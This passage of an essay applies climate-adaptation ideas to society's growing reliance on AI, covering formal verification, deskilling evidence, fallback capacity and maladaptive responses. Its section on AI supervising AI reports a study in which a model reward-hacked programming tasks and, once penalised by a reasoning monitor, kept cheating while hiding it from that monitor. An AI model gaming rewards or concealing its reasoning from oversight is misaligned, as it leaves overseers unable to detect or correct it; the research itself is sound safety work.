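Evaluators have so far responded by using fewer long tasks and by guessing how long some tasks take people. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its tests had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated the time horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from most of a working day to more than a working week. Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

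The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI would need these abilities to take over this kind of checking. The models are much stronger at coding and mathematics, where software can often check answers automatically, so developers can train them on a vast number of attempts.

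### Proofs that a computer can check

For some work, people can avoid reading the output. In formal verification, someone writes a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what a program must do. A person or an AI system then writes a proof that the program meets the specification for every permitted input. A small program called a proof checker rejects the proof if any step does not follow.

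Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review the code. He argues that it doesn't matter if the AI invents nonsense, because the proof checker will reject an invalid proof and the AI will have to try again. People still have to read the specification and trust the checker, but neither the specification nor the checker gets longer as the proof does.

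Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes an extreme example. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of the theorem is 129 pages long, and mathematicians needed months to verify it. Claude, working largely autonomously, took 11 days to write a version that a computer can check. That version has 13 million lines, which would take a person 150 days to read nonstop at one line per second. Nobody has to read them all, because a computer has checked every line and the theorem itself can be stated in one sentence.

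Until recently, such proofs were too expensive for nearly all software. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, an expert verifies about 435 lines a year, and the programmers in He and colleagues' study would almost immediately produce more code than experts could verify.

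In October 2026, Anthropic and a company called Theorem showed how much easier formal verification had become. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries come from a Google project that looks for crashes by running programs on enormous numbers of odd inputs. Such testing can show only that a program survived the inputs tried, while a proof covers every input up to a stated size.

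The seL4 proof shows that the system does what its specification requires. The newer proofs, described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), are narrower and show only that programs starting from 239 particular points will exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They cover inputs under 64 megabytes and assume a simplified model of the processor and operating system. Even so, a technique that used to require years of expert work on one system now works on more than a hundred libraries in a single project. In the model's terms, people no longer need to check these programs for crashes, so the required share has fallen to zero for that property.

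A proof that a program never crashes leaves the rest of its behavior to be checked. A program that exits as soon as it starts will never crash, but it is useless. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may leave out something important. For example, a programmer might ask for a function that sorts a list of names and specify only that the result must be in alphabetical order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The programmer also has to require that the result contain the same names as the original, each the same number of times. With sorting, it is easy to spot the omission and state the missing condition exactly.

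For many other kinds of work, nobody knows how to write down the condition that the output must meet. The benefits office could specify that a payment equals the legal rate multiplied by the number of weeks, and a computer could prove that the software always calculates it correctly, but the office could not specify in the same way whether a claimant's back pain prevents her from working. A lawyer could write a rule about how far she must be able to walk, but someone would still have to judge whether the doctor's letter was convincing and whether the rule was fair to her. Someone also has to judge whether a scientific paper is interesting, which is part of what arXiv's moderators decide.

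Formal verification can still help by leaving people more time for such judgements. Suppose proofs made human review unnecessary for half of all pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied. The reviewers could then cover twice as much of the rest. But output there had been doubling about every eight months. If that continued, the gain would disappear in about eight months unless proofs took over a growing share of the work.

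## Loss of skill and the ability to work without AI

An organisation that cannot check enough of an AI system's output can take some of the work back if its people still know how to do it. Fallback capacity is the ability to do delegated work acceptably when the AI is withdrawn, whether because it breaks down, its supplier raises the price or a court forbids its use. An organisation without this capacity can no longer choose to delegate less, which brings it closer to a soft limit.

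### How fallback capacity erodes

No study appears to have followed an organisation through the whole process, but the invented benefits office can illustrate a likely order.

At first, the caseworkers get less practice and become slower and less sure of themselves, but everyone who knew the job still works there. Then the office stops taking trainees, because the AI now decides the simple claims on which they used to learn. Nothing gets worse that year, but if 5% of the caseworkers leave each year and nobody replaces them, half will have gone within 14 years, even if the rest forget nothing.

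The office then stops updating its old checklists when the law changes, and nobody remembers which clinic to phone about an unclear medical letter. The office cuts its caseworkers from forty to eight. By now the supplier's software holds all the case records, and the office cannot credibly threaten to leave when the contract comes up for renewal.

| Stage | What the office still has | What recovery would take |
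|---|---|---|
| Less practice | All its caseworkers, a little rusty | A few weeks of deciding real claims |
| Fewer trainees | Experienced staff who can teach | One training period, perhaps two years |
| Lost procedures | People who remember how the work was done | A few months of writing it down |
| Staff cuts | Eight caseworkers | Rehiring former staff if they are still available, otherwise several rounds of training |
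| Dependence on the supplier | A contract | All of the above, plus new software and a transfer of records |

These times are guesses, but a simple calculation shows why recovery slows down so much after the staff cuts. Suppose training a caseworker takes two years and each experienced caseworker can train two people at once. The office now handles 40,000 claims a year, which would take 80 caseworkers without AI. If it still had its original 40, it could have 120 after two years. With only eight, it would have 24 after two years, 72 after four, and enough only after six, and with none it could not train anyone.

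The office could also hire people from neighbouring offices, unless those had automated too. Its ability to work without AI therefore depends partly on how much the rest of the profession automates.

The loss of trainees may be the hardest stage to notice, because an office of experienced people could look productive for years after it had stopped training successors. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI use show people applying skills they already have, but reveal much less about whether anyone is learning new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale.

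### Endoscopists in Poland, Norway and Japan

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

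Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked possible growths on the screen and switched on or off automatically depending on the day, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before they had the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 unaided examinations, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

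The study's main weakness is that the doctors were also busier in the second period and saw somewhat different patients. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, against 795 in the first. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

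*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects further criticisms, including that two secondary measures did not fall significantly. The average number of adenomas per examination fell by a fifth and narrowly missed statistical significance, so it hardly counts against the finding. The unchanged number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, is a better reason for doubt.

Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may overstate the benefit of AI because doctors in the unaided group have already become worse at finding adenomas. But busier days or different patients could also have produced these figures by lowering detection both with and without AI.

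A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, in which 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

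| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

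For three years, 53 endoscopists in Japan used AI in some examinations and not in others. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), those who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in their unaided examinations, while the weaker ones showed no significant change. Doctors can improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

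Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors might regain lost skill once they stop using AI, which would reconcile their result with the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. This is plausible, but nobody in Norway measured unaided performance during the AI phase, so the trial could not have recorded a fall followed by a recovery. No published study of AI seems to have recorded one, so it remains an open question whether experts regain the skill they lose, and how quickly.

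The evidence on whether AI makes experienced doctors worse consists of one study that suggests it does, but has a serious confounder, and two that found no such effect. In a reply to letters about the first study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say they designed it to generate hypotheses rather than to settle the question.

### People who are still learning

There is stronger evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a Python library that none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on the library without using AI.

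The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. The paper reports the gap as 17%, and Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without AI. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, perhaps because the programmers without AI had run into more errors (a median of three, compared with one in the AI group) and had to fix them.

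Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four programmers let it write everything, finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven asked it only about concepts, took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two had it write the code, then questioned it about how the code worked, and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who scored well might have done so anyway.

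Shen and Tamkin's assistant was a chatbot, and they expected greater losses with agents, which edit code directly and leave people less to do. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 54 computer science students, who built a small web game with either an agent or a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent users produced better games but understood their own code much less well. When they then had to add features without the agent, they did slightly better than the chatbot users because they started from a better program. Among students whose first versions were equally good, the agent users did worse. Someone who takes work back from an AI may likewise have a system in good condition but a poor grasp of how it works. The study had no group working without AI, so it cannot show how much the chatbot reduced understanding.

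Larger experiments have found similar effects outside programming. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the first, people worked through twelve fraction problems with or without AI, and then everyone did three more without it. The group that started with AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for the other group.

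That gap was probably an overestimate. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with AI could pass by getting the answers from it. The rule removed 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the AI group, which left the AI group with more people who were bad at fractions. In the second trial, Liu and colleagues decided whom to exclude using a test taken before the AI was available. The gap shrank to six points, with 71% for the AI group and 77% for the other, but was still statistically significant. Most of it came from people who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. Those who had asked for hints did about as well as people who had never had AI.

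Better design may prevent some loss of skill. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), feedback on how people were using the AI kept their later unaided scores close to those of people who had worked without AI, though not above them. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of high-school mathematics in which unrestricted AI lowered students' later unaided scores, while a version built to guide them largely avoided the drop.

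Most of these experiments lasted about an hour or less and tested people right afterwards, on tasks they had little reason to care about. A programmer who needed the library for work would presumably go on to learn it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* concludes that recent experiments do not by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill, which seems right.

Records of real practice cover a longer period but cannot show cause and effect. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI replacing their own effort tended to improve more slowly. This pattern did not appear among users linked to the rosters of two elite contests. The paper suggests that qualifying for contests that ban AI selects for people who use it to support their practice. If so, employers might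 benefit from keeping at least one exam that trainees must pass without AI.

### Reliance in ordinary conversations

Experiments do not show how often people come to depend on AI in daily life. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of such dependence in 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Other AI models read and classified the conversations, so no researcher had to see them.

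The researchers mainly studied what they call situational disempowerment, in which someone comes to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. They mostly measured the potential for this, because a transcript rarely reveals a person's values. The most common severe kind was a potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared at that level in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% in software development.

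Sharma and colleagues also rated dependence on AI, calling it severe when a person cannot get through the day without AI. One group of users asked AI about nearly everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first. Severe dependence was rare, but it occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000.

The study shows that some people rely heavily on AI, but not that they have lost any ability, because it covers single conversations and has no record of how the same people managed before. Someone who cannot organise a day without Claude may have struggled just as much before using it. Anthropic was also studying its own product and used its own models as judges.

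Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, so a company that relied on customer satisfaction to detect harmful dependence would probably miss it.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

An outage tests fallback capacity in real conditions only if it lasts longer than the work can wait. The benefits office receives about 770 claims a week, and its eight remaining caseworkers can decide about 77 without the AI. Hardly anyone would notice a one-day failure, but after four weeks nearly 2,800 people would be waiting for a decision. By contrast, an emergency department might be in trouble within an hour.

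The longest test so far of a whole country came in the spring of 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the Italian data protection authority intervened. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of programmers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe. In their first analysis, Italian output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. More people looked for ways around the block, so people regaining access to ChatGPT may explain some of the recovery.

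Their later analysis covered many more programmers and found different effects. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Together, the two analyses suggest that the shutdown did little lasting harm. But ChatGPT was only four months old. Nobody had cut staff or stopped training beginners because of it, and the programmers had been working without it the previous autumn. Italy's shutdown therefore came before their ability to work without AI had much time to erode, and the same shutdown today could have very different effects.

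### How aviation preserves manual flying

Airlines faced this problem decades earlier, because autopilots fly most of a typical flight. The danger became clear in 2009, when ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew lost control of an aircraft they could have kept flying by hand, and all 228 people on board died. Automated systems tend to return control to people when conditions are already difficult, which is when a lack of practice is most dangerous.

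Regulators have responded by making pilots practise. In the United States, an airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. Since 2019, airlines have also had to train pilots in simulators for emergencies, including having to fly manually without reliable speed readings.

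Because the training rules bind every US airline, none can gain an advantage by dropping practice in flying by hand. A law firm that made its junior staff draft contracts without AI would bear the cost alone while its competitors charged less. Even in aviation, requiring practice is easier than checking whether pilots get enough. In 2016, the US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand.

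Some doctors want hospitals to follow the same approach. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, either in simulation or in routine work, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Practice on real patients carries a risk that a flight simulator avoids, because if AI helps to find adenomas, a patient examined without it is more likely to leave with one undetected. No one has shown that such practice works in medicine. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that deskilling currently has no established solution.

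The benefits office would need fairly little manual work to keep its caseworkers in practice. Deciding 5% of claims by hand would mean 2,000 claims a year, which is full-time work for four people. The eight remaining caseworkers could share this work and spend the rest of their time on other tasks. Claimants whose cases were decided by hand would wait longer, but the office would keep people who could do the job and teach it.

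### Skills that nobody needs any more

People have lost many skills to technology without regretting it. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They do not count this as disempowerment, because the sailor can still perceive the world accurately and act on their values. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly argue that a doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps during a colonoscopy can focus more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. They call this skill reallocation and compare it to the effect of calculators.

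The objection is right about many skills, but only where the tool is reliable and people do not need the old skill to supervise it. For example, no one at the benefits office needs to be able to multiply a weekly rate by a number of weeks on paper.

Even GPS does not fully meet the first condition, since an enemy can jam it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation in the late 1990s and resumed in 2015, partly because of fears of attacks on satellite navigation. A weekend sailor who stays near the coast can reasonably decide not to learn it.

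The second condition is harder to meet with AI. People do not need to be good at arithmetic to supervise a calculator, but programmers need to be able to debug to catch an AI's mistakes, and debugging was the skill that suffered most among Shen and Tamkin's programmers. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that doctors who wait for the AI's markings may miss growths that it does not recognise. Van de Sande and colleagues accept this limit to their own argument, and consider reallocation unsafe when institutions fail to preserve the skills people need if the AI is absent, working poorly or misleading.

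As AI improves, people will need to correct it less often and may be able to let more skills go, but someone still has to establish that it has improved. To estimate the benefits office's error rate from a random sample of 1,000 claims, people have to decide those claims independently, which would occupy two caseworkers for a year. The office could therefore manage with far fewer skilled people than before. If it had none, it could not independently check whether the AI was still reliable enough to justify having let the skill go.

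## When adaptation makes the problem worse

A benefits office may look well adapted to AI, with shorter queues and lower costs, until it lets its last skilled caseworkers go. Climate researchers would call this maladaptation. The harm can also fall on people who had no part in the decision.

Maladaptation is one reason AR6 counts responses among the sources of risk. Pörtner and colleagues report growing evidence of maladaptation across many sectors and regions, and have high confidence that some measures against climate change create new risks. Planting trees on land that was never forest, for example, can threaten wildlife, water supplies and food production, especially where people have no secure title to their land. An assessor who assumed every response reduces risk would therefore overestimate how far a community is from its limits.

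Maladaptation differs from failure. A flood warning that nobody receives has failed, and it becomes maladaptive if people who were counting on it stay in homes they would otherwise have left.

### Five kinds of maladaptation

In *Maladaptation*, Barnett and O'Neill (2010) identify five ways a response can do harm and illustrate them with Melbourne's water supply. Rainfall there had been below average every year since late 1996. In 2007, the state government announced a desalination plant and a pipeline to bring in water from farther north.

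| How a response can do harm | Example from Melbourne |
|---|---|
| It raises greenhouse gas emissions | Running the plant would emit more than 900,000 tonnes a year |
| It burdens the most vulnerable people | Water prices would rise by about 11% a year until 2013, which hurts poor households most |
| It costs much more than the alternatives | Recycled wastewater could supply 42% more water for 60% of the cost |
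| It reduces the incentive to adapt | Households that had learned to save water would have less reason to continue |
| It narrows later choices | The projects tie up money and institutions for decades |

Barnett and O'Neill judge each response against its alternatives, so a water plant's high cost does not make it maladaptive if the city has no cheaper way to get water.

### Sea walls

Pörtner and colleagues have high confidence that sea walls protect people and property in the short term but can increase their exposure in the long term, unless the walls are part of a long-range plan. The added exposure comes from how people respond to the wall's protection.

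People build behind levees. Ding, Lin and colleagues, in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, combined records of thousands of American levees with about 70 years of land-use data. After a levee went up, construction sped up more on the land it protected than in the surrounding area.

In the invented coastal town, the sea overtops the flood wall once in 1,000 years on average, and every 70 cm of sea-level rise makes that ten times as frequent. If 1,000 houses stand behind the wall and all of them flood when it is overtopped, the town can expect an average of one flooded house a year. If builders add 4,000 more houses behind the wall, it can expect five. With only the original houses, the sea would have to rise about 49 cm to cause the same increase, because 70 × log10(5) is about 49. The new houses therefore add as much expected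 flooding as nearly a century of sea-level rise at 5 mm a year.

The town may still be much safer than it would have been without a wall, but leaving has become harder. Buying out 5,000 households costs about five times as much as buying out 1,000, and all of them will probably want a higher wall instead. The IPCC's *Cities and Settlements by the Sea* describes the same pattern, in which protection attracts development and residents come to expect continued protection. If the sea rises enough, protection eventually becomes unaffordable.

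Governments find it hard to break this cycle even when they foresee it. Few people would settle on a floodplain if they knew the government would never protect it, but they know it will build a levee once enough houses are standing. *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments* (Ouazad and Kahn, 2025) models this problem using the levees that followed the US Flood Control Act of 1936. In its simulations, a government that can commit in advance builds levees and then lets them gradually decay, while one that cannot commit builds a much larger system, which draws three to four times as many people into the floodplain. *Sea Level Rise and Urban Adaptation in Jakarta* (Hsiao, 2023) finds a similar effect in a model of the city's proposed sea wall, which would discourage people from moving inland even over the long run.

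The people who benefit from a flood defence are often not the ones who bear its risks. According to UC Davis, the Sny levee system prevents about $51 million of flood damage a year, mostly to farming. But up to a third of the homes behind it face a higher risk of damage than they would without it, because levee failures are catastrophic. In The Jakarta Post's *Maladaptation how not to cope with climate change* (2022), Kwame Owusu-Daaku, who studied a fishing village in Ghana, explains that sea walls protected it so well that a developer took over the land for luxury chalets and the villagers had to leave.

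Policy can limit this problem. Ding and Lin's team found that American regulation may gradually have reversed the rush to build behind levees, and Hsiao found that incentives to settle inland reduce the problem in Jakarta.

### Fire suppression

AR6 also lists putting out wildfires as maladaptive in ecosystems that depend on fire. The familiar reason is that unburned wood becomes fuel for later fires. *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change and fuel accumulation* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) describes a second, immediate effect. Crews can easily put out mild fires but can do little about extreme ones, so the fires that still burn are mostly extreme ones.

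Crews fight at least some fires in almost every landscape, so researchers have few places without firefighting to use for comparison. Kreider and colleagues therefore simulated thousands of fires under identical conditions and varied only how crews fought them. Maximum suppression made the average fire more severe by about as much as 102 years of drying from climate change would. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% when nobody fought them. As the simulated climate dried, the burned area doubled every 14 years instead of every 39.

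Fire suppression reduced the total area burned, so people who live beside a forest have good reason to want it. Kreider and colleagues recommend letting mild fires burn where it is safe.

### From a label to a continuum

Sea walls and firefighting both do some good and some harm, so it is hard to call either simply adaptive or maladaptive. In *Navigating the continuum between adaptation and maladaptation*, Reckien, Magnan and colleagues (2023) place each response on a scale between the two. They first assess how many people it could help, then score its effects from 1 (harmful) through 2 (neutral or mixed) to 4 (very beneficial) on six criteria: ecosystems, greenhouse gas emissions, the potential for systemic change, low-income groups, women and girls, and marginalised ethnic groups.

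They applied this to 24 kinds of adaptation, using published case studies. The average score was 2.3, which means slightly more good than harm. Changing diets and wasting less food scored highest, at 3.2. Insurance scored 1.4, partly because it often excludes poor people. Sea walls and other hard coastal defences scored lowest, at 1.0.

The score for coastal defences mainly reflects side effects, because none of the six criteria measures how much flooding a wall prevents. Reckien and colleagues say that no option sits at either end of the continuum, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 1.0 on a scale that starts at 1. They also acknowledge that many scores are missing, that giving all six criteria equal weight is debatable, and that averaging hides local circumstances. Flood defences for poor neighbourhoods, for instance, did better than most.

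The framework also has no separate criterion for whether an adaptation narrows later choices. The IPCC's *Decision-Making Options for Managing Risk*, which contains an earlier version of the assessment, notes that the literature it used provides little information about lock-in or how effects change over time. For AI, it makes sense to add that criterion from Barnett and O'Neill's list. The AI counterparts below are an inference, since neither paper discusses AI.

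| Climate criterion | Counterpart for a response to AI |
|---|---|
| Number of people it could help | Number of people it could protect from AI's errors or misuse |
| Ecosystems | Institutions that other people rely on, such as schools and courts |
| Greenhouse gas emissions | Whether the response leads to more delegation |
| Systemic change | Whether it changes how people organise the work or treats one symptom |
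| Low-income groups, women and girls, marginalised ethnic groups | The same groups, and others whom AI systems tend to treat badly |
| Later choices (from Barnett and O'Neill) | Whether people can still reverse or replace the response |

### Human approval that becomes a formality

Many laws require human oversight of automated decisions. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

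Being aware of this problem may not be enough to prevent it. In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students watch gauges in a simulated flight, some with a usually reliable automated aid and some without. When the aid missed events, students using it responded to only 59% of them, while students without it responded correctly to 97% of the same events. Expertise helps only partly. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

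In 2022, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look legitimate. He proposes requiring agencies to show that their oversight works before they rely on it.

There is also evidence that oversight can work. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that when a software fault produced wrong risk scores at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones. The staff had their own information about each family, while Skitka's students and Dratsch's radiologists had to judge quickly in an artificial setting. Having time and independent information probably matters more than requiring a person to approve the decision.

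At the benefits office, approval protects claimants in the appeals that officials have time to understand, but not in the 800 a year at which they only glance. The office gains from those 800 approvals because it meets its deadlines and can say that a person decided every case. Claimants, many of whom are poor or disabled, bear the risk. An official may also take the blame for an error that nobody could have found in the time available. Because the arrangement looks safe, it encourages the office to delegate more. It also narrows later choices, since the records show 2,000 human decisions and give the council no reason to pay for more officials.

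Human approval therefore belongs near the adaptive end of the continuum when officials can disagree with the AI in practice, and near the maladaptive end when they cannot.

### Detectors that accuse honest students

Schools and universities adopted software to detect AI-written essays soon after ChatGPT appeared. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays from an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly classed 61% of them as AI-written, but they made few such mistakes with essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors flag predictable wording, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller and more predictable vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the wording of the essays, the error rate fell to about 12%, so an honest student could have reduced the risk of being accused by using AI.

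OpenAI withdrew its own detector that July because of its low accuracy. Detectors have improved since then. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found in 2025 that the best commercial one made almost no errors on medium-length or longer passages. The 2023 results are therefore a poor guide to the best current software, though not every school uses it.

Even a low error rate produces many false accusations when a detector checks thousands of essays. Suppose students submit 10,000 essays, AI wrote 1,000 of them, and a detector catches 80% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. It flags 800 AI-written essays and 90 honest ones, so about a tenth of the accused students are innocent. If the dishonest students then learn to disguise their text and the detector catches only 10% of it, it flags 100 AI-written essays and the same 90 honest ones. Nearly half of the accused are now innocent.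 Detection, like the fire suppression Kreider and colleagues studied, removes the easy cases and leaves the difficult ones.

Teachers gain because they can keep setting the same essays, and honest students gain if fewer of their classmates cheat. Much of the risk falls on students who write in a second language, including members of marginalised ethnic groups. But the damage is easier to reverse than the damage from a sea wall. Vanderbilt University switched off its detector in August 2023, a few months after the supplier introduced it. A university can still lose time it might have spent on other ways of assessing students, such as oral exams. Detectors would do much less harm if universities treated a result as a reason to talk to the student rather than as proof of cheating.

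### Using AI to supervise AI

When people cannot check all of an AI system's output, a second AI system can check it for them, and this sometimes works. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. For naturally occurring errors, assessors preferred its criticisms to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of comparisons. The model also reported problems that did not exist, but people working with it did this less often than the model did alone. The software company that He and colleagues studied also came to rely on AI reviewers without a sudden drop in quality.

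Supervision can also hide the problem it is meant to catch. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to detect cheating by another that was being trained on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's written reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the actions. The researchers then penalised the model during training whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer revealed the cheating to the monitor. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers not to apply strong pressure of this kind to a model's reasoning.

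Two AI systems may also make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared several hundred language models in 2025 and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Suppose the benefits office's AI makes serious errors in 4% of its 40,000 claims, or 1,600 a year. A second system that catches 90% of them leaves 160. If it makes many of the same mistakes as the first and catches only half, 800 remain. The office cannot tell which of these is happening unless people check a sample of claims. Formal verification avoids this particular problem where it is possible.

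The office gains cheap checks on every claim, and claimants gain too if the checks catch errors. The remaining risk falls on people whose cases both systems get wrong, who are likely to be those with unusual circumstances. The office now delegates the checking as well as the decisions. It can still change course later if it keeps enough human checkers to test both systems, but not if it dismisses them to pay for the second one.

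### Postponing a limit

A maladaptive response can postpone a soft limit and make the next one harder to remove. When the benefits office first fell behind, seven more officials would have solved the problem. Suppose quick approvals hide the shortage for several years, while the office expands until it receives 4,000 appeals a year. It would then need 23 more officials to understand 98% of them. A council that could have afforded seven may be unable to afford 23, which would leave the office at a soft limit.

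Postponing a limit is not maladaptive in itself. The IPCC's paper on coastal cities notes that raising houses can give people time to prepare for larger changes in sea level. The benefits office could also use quick approvals to gain time to train officials, if it counts the appeals nobody has understood and sets a time limit on the arrangement. Pörtner and colleagues have very high confidence that flexible plans that keep options open help to minimise maladaptation, and high confidence that planners should allow for the time it takes to adapt.

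### Judging with hindsight

A response that seems maladaptive can later prove useful, as Barnett and O'Neill's examples show. They cite a desalination plant in Santa Barbara, California, that had stood idle since the early 1990s because of ample rain. The city restarted it in 2017, after years of drought. Melbourne's plant also stood idle at first, but it has since supplied the city in several years. The plants may still have been worse than the alternatives, but their idleness was weak evidence of that. Barnett and O'Neill also warn against applying the label too quickly. Outsiders have often called herders' migration during droughts maladaptive, although detailed studies show that it is a rational and long-established way to keep a livelihood.

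Schipper (2025) reports in *The Maladaptation of Adaptation Research, Policy and Practice* that some policymakers also object that the definition could cover almost any adaptation. The objection is fair if a single harmful side effect makes a response maladaptive, since Reckien and colleagues found some risk of maladaptation in every option they assessed. It is much weaker if responses are placed on a continuum, where one can be rated worse than another without both being called maladaptive. Schipper adds that most organisations do not want to draw attention to their failures, which may also explain some of the discomfort with the word.

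Researchers also disagree about whether maladaptation has to be unintended, as AR6 describes it. Schipper quotes Shah and colleagues, who argue that people should expect maladaptation when unjust systems produce adaptation projects. The Ghanaian developer built chalets deliberately. With AI, a company that requires human approval mainly to protect itself from lawsuits may know that its staff have no time to read the cases.

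The best answer to the charge of hindsight is to make the assessment beforehand. The IPCC's chapter on decision-making recommends this, although it notes that the result depends on who judges and when. Before buying a second AI system to check the first, the benefits office could write down who would bear the consequences if both systems made the same error, what it would take to return to human checking, and how many errors in a human-checked sample would make it stop. If the system later failed, the office could see whether it had ignored a known risk or met one that nobody had foreseen.

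## Whether any limit to adjusting to AI is hard

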